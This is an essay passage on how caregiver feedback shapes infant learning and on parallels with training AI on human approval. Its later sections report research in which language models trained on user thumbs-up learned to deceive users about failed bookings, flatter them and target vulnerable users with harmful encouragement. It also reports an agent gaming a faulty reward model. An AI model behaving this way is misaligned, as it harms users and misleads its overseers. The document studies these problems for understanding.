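Wu and colleagues can't completely rule out the simpler explanation that infants waited until they saw the ball and then noticed that it didn't match the earlier expression. They consider this less likely because infants would have to remember and combine a lot of information at the end. They also leave open whether the infants thought about what the experimenter had expected or had only learned that surprised faces go with unusual events. In each case, the infants used an emotional expression as information. Treating surprise as a reward wouldn't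 explain where they looked, because they had nothing to gain from either colour.

### Which rules mothers insist on

An infant can learn what is in a box from a surprised face, but to learn values she must find out what people care about and how much. In *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) looked for this information in ordinary homes. Observers visited 26 families for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, then returned to 24 of them at 19 months and 22 at 24 months.

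The mothers intervened about ten times an hour. Dahl analysed 1,861 of these situations, of which 120 involved harm to others, such as hitting a brother or the family pet. Another 699 involved danger to the child, such as climbing on furniture, and 1,042 involved mess or other inconvenience.

| Response | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Mess or inconvenience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the mother's interventions that were physical | 18% | 15% | 11% |
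| Share of her commands that were direct, such as "Don't hit your brother" | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Situations where she distracted the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Situations where she softened her response when the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Situations where she compromised or gave in | 2.5% | 7% | 10.3% |
| Situations where the child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |
| Situations where the child protested in words | 3.3% | 5.2% | 7.2% |

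Mothers were most insistent about harm to others, but coders rated danger to the child as physically more harmful. On a scale from 1, for something like too much sun, to 5, for being hit by a car, danger to the child averaged 2.94 and harm to others 2.05. A child who took insistence as a measure of physical danger would therefore get the order wrong. Insistence did match what the mothers said mattered to them. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the importance of stopping harm to others at 3.76, danger at 3.59 and mess at 2.82.

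Like a comparison between two AI outputs, a bare "no" doesn't show how strong the mother's preference is, but her manner can. The rule is negotiable if she says "Oh, honey, I know you want to play with it" and then lets the child hold the phone for a minute, but firm if she holds the child's arm and says "Don't hit your brother".

One refusal to give in reveals very little, since mothers seldom gave in about anything, but repeated refusals reveal more. If each occasion is independent, the rates in the table imply that a mother would hold firm 20 times in a row about 60% of the time for a rule about harming others, and about 11% of the time for a rule about mess. A child who had seen 20 refusals in a row would therefore have fairly good evidence that the rule was one of the serious ones, even if she understood none of the explanations.

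Dahl's study shows that this information is available to children, but not that they learn from it. The children complied most often when the mother was stopping them from hurting someone, and this held when Dahl excluded situations with physical interventions. But they may have stopped because the victim cried or pulled away, or because a quick slap is easier to give up than exploring a cupboard. The children's compliance could also have influenced how the mothers responded, since a mother has no need to give in to a child who has already stopped.

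The mothers' explanations differed too. When they gave a reason for stopping harm to others, it was about the harm 63% of the time. Dahl also mentions an experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues that separated the prohibition from the consequences. Preschoolers saw an adult forbid an unfamiliar action that either hurt a puppet or made a box produce a sound. They treated the action as a moral violation when it hurt the puppet, but as a breach of convention or no violation when it made the sound. So at that age, at least, children pay attention to what an action does as well as to the adult's objection.

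All the families lived in one metropolitan area of the western United States, and 77% of the caregivers had college degrees. Parents elsewhere may teach the same rule differently. Dahl cites Jean Briggs's observation that the Inuit families she lived with rarely corrected very young children explicitly. To find out whether children learn from a caregiver's insistence itself, researchers would have to vary the insistence while keeping the forbidden action and its consequences the same, then see which rules the children later treated as more serious.

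### How replies shape babbling

Experiments with babbling come closer to showing cause and effect, because researchers can control when adults reply. They test *contingency*, which means that a partner's response depends on what the learner has just done. A mother who smiles whenever her baby says "ba" is responding contingently. If she smiles just as often but at random, the baby can't learn anything about "ba" from her smiles.

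The idea for one such experiment came from songbirds. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* describes how female cowbirds move a wing after a male sings a song they prefer, and this influences what young males learn to sing. Researchers looked for something similar in human infants. Eight-month-olds made more sounds, and more speech-like ones, when adults responded to their sounds than when the responses came at unrelated times, according to the summary in *An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation* (Marklund, Marklund and Gustavsson, 2021).

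A later experiment varied what mothers said as well as when they said it. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, explain how it worked with nine-month-olds:

1. Some mothers answered their infant's babbling with a long, clear vowel.
2. Others answered with words that alternated consonants and vowels.
3. For comparison, other infants heard mothers' replies that were out of step with their own babbling.

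Infants whose caregivers replied promptly with vowels produced clear vowels more often, and those whose caregivers replied promptly with words produced consonant-vowel syllables more often. Infants who heard badly timed replies picked up neither pattern.

Both the timing and the content of the replies mattered. The two groups that received prompt replies each moved towards the sounds they heard. If a prompt reply were only a reward, both groups should have babbled more of their existing sounds. The infants could probably make the new sounds before the experiment, so they had changed which sounds they used rather than acquired a new skill.

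Live interaction also affects how infants hear speech. Young infants can distinguish sounds in languages they have never heard, but this ability declines sharply between 6 and 12 months. Terrace and colleagues cite an experiment in which nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes spent 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers. These infants continued to distinguish Mandarin sounds, while infants who had heard the same speakers only on video or audio didn't. A recording contains much the same speech but lacks both a live person's responses and their physical presence, so this experiment doesn't isolate contingency as well as the one on babbling.

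In everyday life, infants and adults influence each other. *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* describes a feedback loop in which adults reply more to sounds that resemble speech, and infants then make more of those sounds. This can happen without the adults intending to teach.

### Four kinds of caregiver feedback in a simulation

Researchers can control a mother's replies during a short experiment, but they can't ethically raise a child on only one kind of feedback. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) limited language models to one kind of feedback instead. They trained small models on up to 10 million words of caregivers' speech from CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations between children and adults.

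They then used a version of RLHF with caregivers in place of annotators. For each kind of feedback, a reward model learned to predict how a caregiver would respond to a child's sentence. The language model trained on these predictions, without any live conversation.

The table shows how much this training changed the estimated chance that an automatic checker would judge a model's sentence grammatical. The third and fourth rows are two parts of what Liu and colleagues call "communicative feedback".

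| Feedback | What earned a sentence a high score | Change after 1 million words | Change after 10 million words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural alignment | A reply that reuses its grammatical pattern | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Semantic contingency | A reply close to it in meaning | −9.2 points | −6.1 points |
| Clarification requests | Few replies such as "Huh?" or "What?" | +5.0 points | +3.1 points |
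| Acknowledgements | Replies such as "Okay" or "Yeah" | +1.7 points | +1.7 points |
| Affective feedback | Warm replies such as "That's amazing!" | −3.8 points | −3.1 points |

The small gain from acknowledgements could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues measured structural alignment by counting pairs of neighbouring word types. Suppose a child says "The dog runs" and her father replies "The cat sleeps here." Her sentence contains the pairs article–noun and noun–verb. His contains both, plus verb–adverb, so the score is two out of three. If she had said "Dog the runs", the same reply would have scored zero. Adults mostly speak grammatically, so they are more likely to reuse a child's pattern when it is correct. A learner can benefit from this even if the adult does not intend to teach grammar.

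Semantic contingency had the opposite effect, possibly because adults often repeat a child's mistake in corrected form. If a child says "He a lion" and her mother answers "Yes, he's a lion", the reply gets a high score because it is almost identical in meaning. A child could compare the two sentences and notice the missing word. The language model received only the score, which rewarded the mistake, and "He a lion" was one of the sentences it produced after training. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of reducing a rich reply to one number than about the value of staying on topic.

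The grammatical gains were also narrow. Liu and colleagues tested the models on *minimal pairs*, such as "The dogs are barking" and "The dogs is barking", to see whether they gave the correct sentence a higher probability. None of the caregiver signals reliably improved the scores. The models may have learned to favour safe types of sentence without learning grammatical rules they could apply elsewhere. A reward model that targeted grammar directly did improve the scores, but it had trained on sentences from the same tests, so this doesn't show that ordinary feedback could have done the same.

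Although both kinds of feedback made the models less grammatical, warm replies led to longer sentences, and replies close in meaning led to more varied vocabulary. The kind of reply that most harmed the models' grammar appears to help real children learn words. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes a study in which McGillion and colleagues trained caregivers of 12-month-olds to notice what the child was interested in and talk about it. Among poorer families, the children's vocabularies then grew faster.

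The simulation didn't test smiles or tones of voice, because Liu and colleagues identified warmth only from the words in transcripts. It also used only one kind of small model. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rank caregiver signals on one scale from poor to rich. "That's amazing!" does little to teach grammar, but it may keep a child talking. A mother's refusal to give in teaches no grammar either, but it could help her child learn that hitting is worse than spilling.

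## What is lost when caregiver signals are absent or reduced

We can also learn what caregivers' signals do for a child by studying what happens when they are missing or disrupted. A mother may freeze for a minute or two, or she may keep smiling and talking but at moments unrelated to what her baby is doing. A deaf child may have attentive parents whose speech she can't hear. A child in an orphanage may spend years with hardly any caregiver at all. The signals that remain differ in each case, so evidence about one kind of loss can't establish the effects of another.

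### A still face and a replayed one

Tronick and others introduced the standard test of a brief interruption in caregiver signals, the *still-face* procedure, in 1978. Terrace and colleagues describe three phases: a mother plays with her baby as usual, then looks at the baby with a neutral expression without speaking or touching, then starts playing again. From about two months of age, babies reliably look at her less and smile less while her face is still.

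The reaction may begin even earlier. In *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017) tested 84 babies in their first days of life, with an experimenter in place of the mother. She responded to each baby for three minutes, kept her face still for three, and then responded again for three. The babies looked at her for an average of 17 seconds in the first phase, 13 in the second and 11 in the third. Their crying rose from under half a second to about 7 seconds and then 8. When she repeated the test, usually a day or more later, the still face upset them again, but this time they looked back at her more often once she started responding again.

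Two other research groups found no still-face effect in newborns. Tiredness could also explain some of the crying, because it kept increasing after the experimenter began interacting again. However, in an earlier study by Nagy, newborns whom the experimenter kept engaging for a similar length of time showed none of these changes.

A still face removes expression, voice, touch and responsiveness all at once, so it can't show which of them the baby misses. The *replay* procedure removes only responsiveness. Mother and baby first play over a video link, and then the baby sees a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier. She smiles, talks and pauses just as before, but she is responding to what the baby did in the earlier session.

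Suppose a baby smiles half the time, and her mother smiles in 70% of the seconds that follow the baby's smiles and 20% of the others. During live play, knowing whether the baby has just smiled provides about 0.19 bits of information about whether the mother will smile. During the replay the mother still smiles 45% of the time, but if her smiles are unrelated to what the baby is doing now, the information falls to zero.

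By four months, and in some studies earlier, babies react to the replay much as they do to a still face, so they seem to expect responses to what they do as well as friendly faces and voices. But the live session comes first, so some babies may also be tired or bored by the time the recording starts. According to *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the "Uncanny Valley"*, only a person can play the live partner in this test because the partner has to react flexibly, so the results can't show whether babies would be equally upset by a machine that stopped responding to them.

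Neither procedure measures learning. A baby who cries at a still face has noticed the interruption, but a few minutes of it doesn't necessarily reduce what she learns. The babbling experiment is better evidence that badly timed responses impair learning, because infants whose mothers' replies were mistimed did not pick up the new sound pattern.

### Losing touch in Germany and Ecuador

Most still-face studies come from Western countries, where parents spend a lot of time face to face with their babies. *Universality without uniformity* (Wefers, Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2022) compared babies in Münster, Germany, with babies in Kichwa communities in the Andes of northern Ecuador, where many mothers carry their infants on their backs for much of the day. The researchers expected each group to react most strongly to losing the kind of contact it was used to.

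A local woman the babies didn't know visited each home when the baby was 3 months old and again at 4.5 months. In the still-face test, she smiled and talked without touching the baby, then held a neutral expression for 90 seconds. In a new "no-touch" test, she moved the baby's arms and legs and then held the baby close, keeping a neutral face and looking at a spot behind the baby. She then put the baby back in the seat and stopped responding. The table shows the share of time the 3-month-olds spent on each behavior before and during the interruption.

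| Test and reaction | Münster, before | Münster, during | Kichwa, before | Kichwa, during |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still face: looking at her | 56% | 38% | 69% | 24% |
| Still face: signs of pleasure | 29% | 11% | 25% | 8% |
| Still face: signs of distress | 8% | 14% | 7% | 13% |
| No touch: looking at her | 34% | 35% | 59% | 29% |
| No touch: signs of pleasure | 15% | 13% | 21% | 5% |
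| No touch: signs of distress | 5% | 21% | 6% | 22% |

Both groups reacted to the still face. The Münster babies should have reacted more strongly, but at 3 months the Kichwa babies' gaze decreased more, and at 4.5 months the groups didn't reliably differ. Wefers and colleagues suggest that so much face-to-face attention was new and exciting for the Kichwa babies. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

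The results of the no-touch test were closer to the prediction. Babies in both groups became distressed, but only the Kichwa babies looked away and showed less pleasure, and the same happened at 4.5 months. Perhaps the Münster babies had never taken the handling as an invitation to interact, because the woman wouldn't meet their eyes. The distress is harder to interpret, since any baby may object to being moved from someone's arms back into a seat. Each comparison also included only 18 to 27 babies.

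The same touch can be a social signal for one baby and just handling for another, depending on what each is used to. Touch can also partly replace facial expressions. Wefers and colleagues cite an experiment by Stack and Muir in which the still-face effect shrank when adults kept touching the baby.

### Deaf children with hearing parents

These babies lost one kind of contact for a minute and a half, but a deaf child may be cut off from her parents' speech for years. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90–95% of deaf and hard-of-hearing people have hearing families, who often know little about deafness or sign language when the child is born. These parents tend to use sound to get the child's attention and have trouble keeping it. Studies have also found them less responsive and more directive than other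 parents. Deaf parents use sight and touch, and share a language with the child from birth.

The lack of a shared language has lasting effects. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* reports that deaf people who had signed from birth were better than later learners at American Sign Language grammar and vocabulary-based analogies, whatever age they entered a signing school. Later learners did best if they had started at such a school by age six.

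Deaf children with hearing parents can avoid this delay. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* describes research on the vocabularies of deaf children whose hearing families had introduced signing by age three. Those who had seen signing by six months knew as many signs as the control group. But only a minority of hearing parents choose to sign with their deaf child, and many receive advice against it.

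Children who miss early conversation also take longer to understand what other people believe. Psychologists usually test this with a *false-belief task*. In one version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. A child who answers "in the box" has not taken into account that Sally doesn't know the ball was moved.

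*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) describes a study in which Peterson and Siegal gave three such tasks to several groups of children.

| Children | Number | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaf, with a deaf signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf, from hearing families, learned to sign later | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
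| Moderate to severe hearing loss, brought up with speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers did worse than hearing children half their age. The three deaf groups didn't differ significantly in non-verbal intelligence or in how well their teachers thought they used language at the time of the study. This suggests that missing earlier conversation held the late signers back.

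Meristo and Surian also describe an eye-tracking study that required no answers, so a child could not fail just because a question was hard to follow. Deaf toddlers just under two, with hearing parents, did worse than hearing toddlers at anticipating what someone with a false belief would do, but did just as well when the belief was true. Each group had only ten children.

Martín and colleagues reviewed 97 studies, 88 of which compared deaf and hearing people on tests of understanding other minds. Hearing people did better in 57 of those 88, while the other 31 had mixed results or showed no difference.

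Keeping track of what other people have seen matters for learning from feedback. A child who can't do this may think she has her father's permission when he didn't scold her only because he was in another room, much as the assistant misread the woman's silence about "brighter days".

### Whether the particular channel matters

In Peterson and Siegal's study, deaf children of signing parents understood beliefs at least as well as hearing children did, which suggests that hearing itself isn't essential. Speech can also support this understanding if children have access to it early enough. Meristo and Surian describe 25 children who received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, at about twelve months. At four or five, they scored 3.80 out of 6 on a scale of understanding other minds, compared with 3.96 for hearing children. In another study, only 8% of children who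 had received implants between the ages of two and five passed all the false-belief tasks, compared with 71% of hearing preschoolers. Other implant studies have less clear results, and many of them tested fewer than twenty children.

Seeing people's faces and actions does not seem to be enough to learn to understand false beliefs. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) studied deaf adults who had grown up without a conventional language and communicated through gestures of their own. These adults had watched other people all their lives but had not learned to understand false beliefs. Nicaraguans who learned sign language late fall between these adults and people who learned a language early. In a study by Morgan and Kegl, 10 of the 11 who had learned it before age ten passed a picture-based false-belief test,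 compared with 4 of the 11 who had learned it after twelve. The late learners could describe some mental states but often left out ignorance and deception.

Signing at home may not be enough either, if the child loses access to sign language elsewhere. Meristo and others tested 61 deaf children in Estonia and Sweden on eight tasks. Children who had signed from birth and attended schools that used both signing and speech averaged 6.59, nearly the same as hearing children (6.56). Those who had signed from birth but attended schools that taught through speech and lip-reading averaged 4.46, no better than late signers.

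None of these studies assigned children to families or schools at random, and deaf parents differ from hearing ones in more than their language. There is also contrary evidence from deaf college students. Nine who had signed from birth did no better than the others on advanced tests, though the tests were probably written, which would have favoured good readers of English.

On balance, the particular sense seems to matter much less than whether a child can take part early on in conversations about things nobody can see, such as what another person thinks. Speech and signing both allow this, but smiles, frowns and pointing do not, however many a child gets. This somewhat supports the idea that language is a richer signal than expression, though deaf children mostly miss out on ordinary talk, only part of which is feedback on their own behaviour.

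### The Bucharest trial

Most children who grow up in institutions differ from other children before they arrive, so comparing the two groups can't show what effect the institution had. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by choosing at random which children would leave. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* (Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. Researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 30 months from six institutions, assigned half to foster families and left the rest in their usual care. They also followed a group of children who had never lived in an institution.

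The researchers did not stop officials from moving children later, and many in the usual-care group eventually joined families. By age 12, the usual-care group had spent an average of 44% of their lives in institutions, compared with 15% for the foster-care group. The trial therefore compares earlier with later family care, so it probably understates the effects of spending a whole childhood in an institution.

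At about 12, the children played a game where they pressed a key at the right moment to hit a cartoon piñata. Stars on the piñata showed whether a hit was worth 0, 1, 2 or 4 points, and the points counted towards a $10 prize. When more points were at stake, accuracy increased by about the same amount in children who had never been in an institution and in the foster-care group. Accuracy changed significantly less in the usual-care group. Sheridan and colleagues call this adjustment to the points *reward responsivity*, because a child who knows what the stars mean may still not care about the points.

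In a second task, the children pressed the key that matched a number on the screen, without being told that the numbers sometimes followed a repeating sequence of ten. The foster-care group learned the sequence better than the usual-care group but not as well as children who had never been in an institution. Family care, which began at an average age of almost two, therefore seems to have fully restored the children's response to reward but only partly restored their ability to learn patterns, though comparing two such different tasks is risky.

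Sheridan and colleagues offer two explanations. Children in institutions may receive fewer rewards, since caregivers supply most of an infant's food, affection and closeness. Or they may receive too little contingent care, meaning care that responds to what they do. A baby whose crying brings someone on some days and nobody on others has little chance to learn that her actions have effects. The second explanation fits the replay experiments well, but the trial can't distinguish between them.

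The results for language were less encouraging. In *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*, Humphreys, Machlin and colleagues (2020) tested 129 of the participants at age 18 on how many words they understood.

| Group | Number | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never in an institution | 40 | 105.4 |
| Assigned to foster care | 47 | 89.3 |
| Assigned to usual care | 42 | 84.3 |

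The five-point difference between the two assigned groups could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from foster care. Young people who had spent more of their lives in institutions understood fewer words, but time in institutions wasn't randomly assigned, and the children who left early may have been the ones already doing well. The large gap between both groups and the children who had never been in an institution has the same weakness.

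Besides feedback, these institutionalised children lacked a stable caregiver, saw far less of adults, and missed out on conversation, play, affection and comfort. Foster care provided many of these at once. Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019), in *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, say it was designed to provide more available, sensitive, stimulating and affectionate care. They found that stressful events at age 12 predicted behaviour problems at 16 in the usual-care group but not in the foster-care group. Any part of the foster care could be responsible for that difference.

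The trial provides strong evidence that family care improves how children respond to rewards, but weak evidence about feedback in particular. It also provides little evidence about values. The outcome most closely related to values comes from a 2015 analysis that Sheridan and colleagues cite, in which foster care reduced callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt, in boys.

### An artificial learner whose caregiver leaves

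Researchers can remove feedback from a simulated learner without changing anything else. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) did this in *Value Internalization* to study how a learner can retain what a caregiver taught it after the caregiver is gone.

The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. It can turn on the spot or move forward, and each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. While the caregiver is present, the agent gets a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square, after which a new grid appears. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 rounds of up to 20 moves each.

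If the square is four steps ahead, walking there while the caregiver is watching gives a net reward of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. After she leaves, the same walk gives −0.18, so the agent does better by staying where it is. An ordinary reinforcement learner discovers this quickly, and its performance drops to zero. This happens only because it is still learning. A chatbot whose weights stay fixed after training keeps its behaviour when annotators stop giving feedback, but it also can't learn anything new from their approval.

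Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave a second agent an *internal social reward model*. While the caregiver is present, a separate network learns to predict her reward for each action in each situation. When she leaves, its predictions take the place of her rewards. The agent tries to maximise the total over time of

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where R_e is the reward from the environment (here, the cost of moving), R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the predicted one. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent.

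This agent went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also keep learning on its own. After training with one obstacle and then practising alone with five, it did better than an agent that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as well as one that still received her real rewards. Predicting whether an action deserves a reward is easier than planning a route, so the reward model can work in a new environment before the agent knows how to act there.

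The internal model can also learn to reward helping. In another version, a boulder blocked a second player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agent whenever that player reached the green square. After she left, the ordinary agent stopped moving the boulder, but the agent with the internal model kept moving it in layouts it hadn't seen before.

All this depends on how well the agent has learned to predict the rewards. Each doubling of the number of observed rewards cut its prediction error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, that agent collected more and more internal reward but reached the green square less and less often. It had found loops that the faulty model scored highly, much as the virtual dogs found loops that earned praise for partial progress, and the caregiver was no longer there to correct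 it.

So a learner does worse if it leaves its caregiver too early. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a learner is ready for independence when one more piece of feedback would improve its internal model too little to justify giving it. They admit that their caregiver gives the simplest possible signal, a number for the right outcome. A real parent would probably praise the child for moving the boulder, and this agent would then conclude that moving boulders was the goal. A richer signal could prevent that mistake, but only if the learner could interpret it.

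### Whether raising a child resembles training an AI system

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their internal model to the reward model in RLHF, and annotators to caregivers. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues more broadly that people have always faced a version of the alignment problem, because each generation has to raise intelligent beings who will act on their own. Caregivers pass on the values of earlier generations. They also give children a safe place to experiment, so that the children can revise or reject those values when circumstances change.

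Gopnik sees this freedom as part of the solution, because people are often wrong about their own goals and a machine that only carried out its users' wishes would repeat their mistakes. Her evidence is broad. Cultures have changed their goals over generations, and those goals have, by and large, still served people's interests. Psychologists have also shown that caregivers and children have abilities suited to this kind of exchange, such as an intuitive sense of how to teach. She offers caregiving as one possible key to alignment but doesn't explain how engineers would build it into a training method.

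Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that parents train children in the sense that engineers train neural networks. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his view of the brain as two systems. One learns from experience, starting from something like random weights, and the other is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards that guide the learning. On this view, the child's reward function comes from evolution, with terms for things like food, pain and being liked, and parents are part of the environment in which the child pursues those rewards.

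Byrnes illustrates the difference with a Go program that learns by playing against paid human opponents. The opponents affect what it learns, but they can't make it play the way they would like. They can encourage behavior they approve of only by losing on purpose, and the program will mostly learn to exploit their weaknesses. An annotator in RLHF, by contrast, can change the reward itself by marking the better of two answers.

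Praise gives parents little control over how a child learns to think, because they can't see her thoughts. They may praise her a few times a day, and she may not enjoy it. If she finds defiant thoughts satisfying, that satisfaction can reinforce them thousands of times a day, each time just as the thought occurs.

Byrnes's evidence is mainly heritability research, which he takes to show that, abuse and neglect aside, adult personality depends a good deal on genes and very little on parenting. Parents may influence how a child behaves at home, but that influence mostly fades when she grows up and finds other habits that suit her inborn rewards better. He accepts some exceptions, such as regional accents and certain phobias.

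Gopnik is sceptical about this kind of evidence. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025, she discusses whether twin studies make sense at all and rejects the nature against nurture framing. A simpler reply is that heritability studies explain differences between people, so they can miss whatever all the families in a population teach. If every parent in a town taught children not to hit, differences in parenting would explain none of the differences in how often adults hit each other, even if they had all learned the rule at home. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner take the large differences between cultures in what people find rewarding, from spicy food to money, as a sign that learning matters a great deal.

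Byrnes can accept much of this. He cites the rapid change in American attitudes to gay marriage as evidence that people keep learning throughout their lives, which counts against the view that parents fix a child's values early. But the example also shows that other people can change what someone values, as long as the change appeals to drives that person already has. The Bucharest evidence doesn't settle the question either, because he excludes severe neglect from his claim.

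The disagreement is clearest in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's equation, which adds the caregiver's reward at full strength. Suppose a child finds praise a tenth as rewarding as her caregiver intends. The 0.4 reward for reaching the green square becomes 0.04, which is less than the 0.045 penalty for a single step, so she has no reason to go there even when she is standing next to it. The agent's internal model also stays the same after the caregiver leaves. But on Byrnes's account, an animal that has learned to like the smell of cheese because food used to follow it will stop liking the smell if the food stops coming. A value acquired through praise should likewise fade unless something else in the person's life keeps rewarding it.

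Engineers can deliver rewards more easily than parents can, by writing them directly into the training process. But they also have to supply the motivations a child is born with. In *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes calls it a tempting mistake to think that raising a human-level AI system in a loving family would be enough to make it safe. A child who wants her parents to like her has a reason to care what they think before they have taught her anything. A machine has such a reason only if its designers build one in or its training happens to produce one. If it ends up wanting its designers' approval, it may look for easier ways to get it than behaving well.

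## When a system learns to win approval by manipulation

One easy way to win approval is to manipulate the person who gives it. Suppose the woman writes her own letter to Ruth and asks the assistant what it thinks. The letter is clumsy and one line will hurt Ruth, but the assistant calls it beautiful, and the woman clicks thumbs-up. If she found out that the assistant calls every letter beautiful because praise earns clicks, she would want to withdraw her thumbs-up. This is *feedback gaming*, getting favourable feedback by means the person would reject if they understood them.

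Some undeserved approval comes from an honest mistake rather than manipulation. Suppose the assistant gets the date of Tom's funeral wrong and she approves the letter without noticing. She would reject the date if she knew, but the error didn't help win her approval, so her clicks don't teach the assistant to prefer wrong dates to right ones. Flattery can be harmless too. If she has had a terrible week and asks to hear the good parts first, she knows why the praise comes first.

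The assistant can learn to do this without planning to, because training makes an answer that earned approval more likely, whatever the reason for the approval. The virtual dogs that circled for praise exploited a flaw in how people reward partial progress, and the agent with the undertrained internal reward exploited errors in its own predictions. An assistant that games feedback exploits what the person knows, believes or finds hard to resist. Wherever this happens, it contradicts the fourth premise of the argument for richer feedback, that training instils the value and not the pursuit of the signal.

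### Training on clicks from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the role of its users and rated its answers thumbs up or down. In each round, the model talked to many of these users, and training then made it more likely to give the kinds of answers they liked and less likely to give the kinds they disliked. The rounds continued with the updated model until user satisfaction stopped rising.

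| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style chat about a harmful urge, such as drug use | Support for the urge | Encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Hearing nothing about an error | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | The pleasant experience they had if they went ahead | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
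| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its answers, and its safety training discouraged the harmful behaviour. It still learned that behaviour within a few rounds. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, did the same.

The booking case is the most worrying for ordinary use because its users are typical. They want a ticket, are pleased to hear they have one, and can't see that the tool failed, so almost anyone in their position would click thumbs up.

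In the therapy chats, by contrast, many real people would reward a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only some users rewarded encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

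A hypothetical example shows why training would teach a system to treat such a small group differently. Suppose most users approve of sound advice 70% of the time and of encouragement 10%. The vulnerable 2% approve of sound advice 30% of the time and of encouragement 90%.

| Policy | Overall approval |
| --- | --- |
| Encourage everyone | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6% |
| Give everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 30% = 69.2% |
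| Encourage only the vulnerable users | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4% |

Targeting raises overall approval by 1.2 points, which a developer could easily miss. But it triples approval among vulnerable users, so training strongly rewards the model for telling them apart from other users. The targeting didn't show up on published benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity either, where the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

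These users were programs, and their prompts made some of them easy to manipulate. The experiment shows what happens when a model is trained on such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues admit that the smoking scenario in particular is unrealistic. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which RLHF taught models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding answers, which at least suggests that real people can be fooled in milder ways.

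### Two remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round. This did little in the therapy chats, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so the benchmarks overstated the gain in safety.

As a second remedy, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, however much the users had liked them. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no, and one that turned the rejected conversations into examples of what to avoid. The filters often helped, but none was clearly best.

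In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is arguably worse, because users who were lied to soon discover that they have no ticket, while users who decide to stay at home may never learn that the booking failed. In the therapy and political chats, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned the harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

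Asking the model to reason before answering didn't help much. The therapy model's private reasoning almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no reasoning. Sometimes it proposed deceiving users for their own benefit.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

A milder case reached the public a few months later, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

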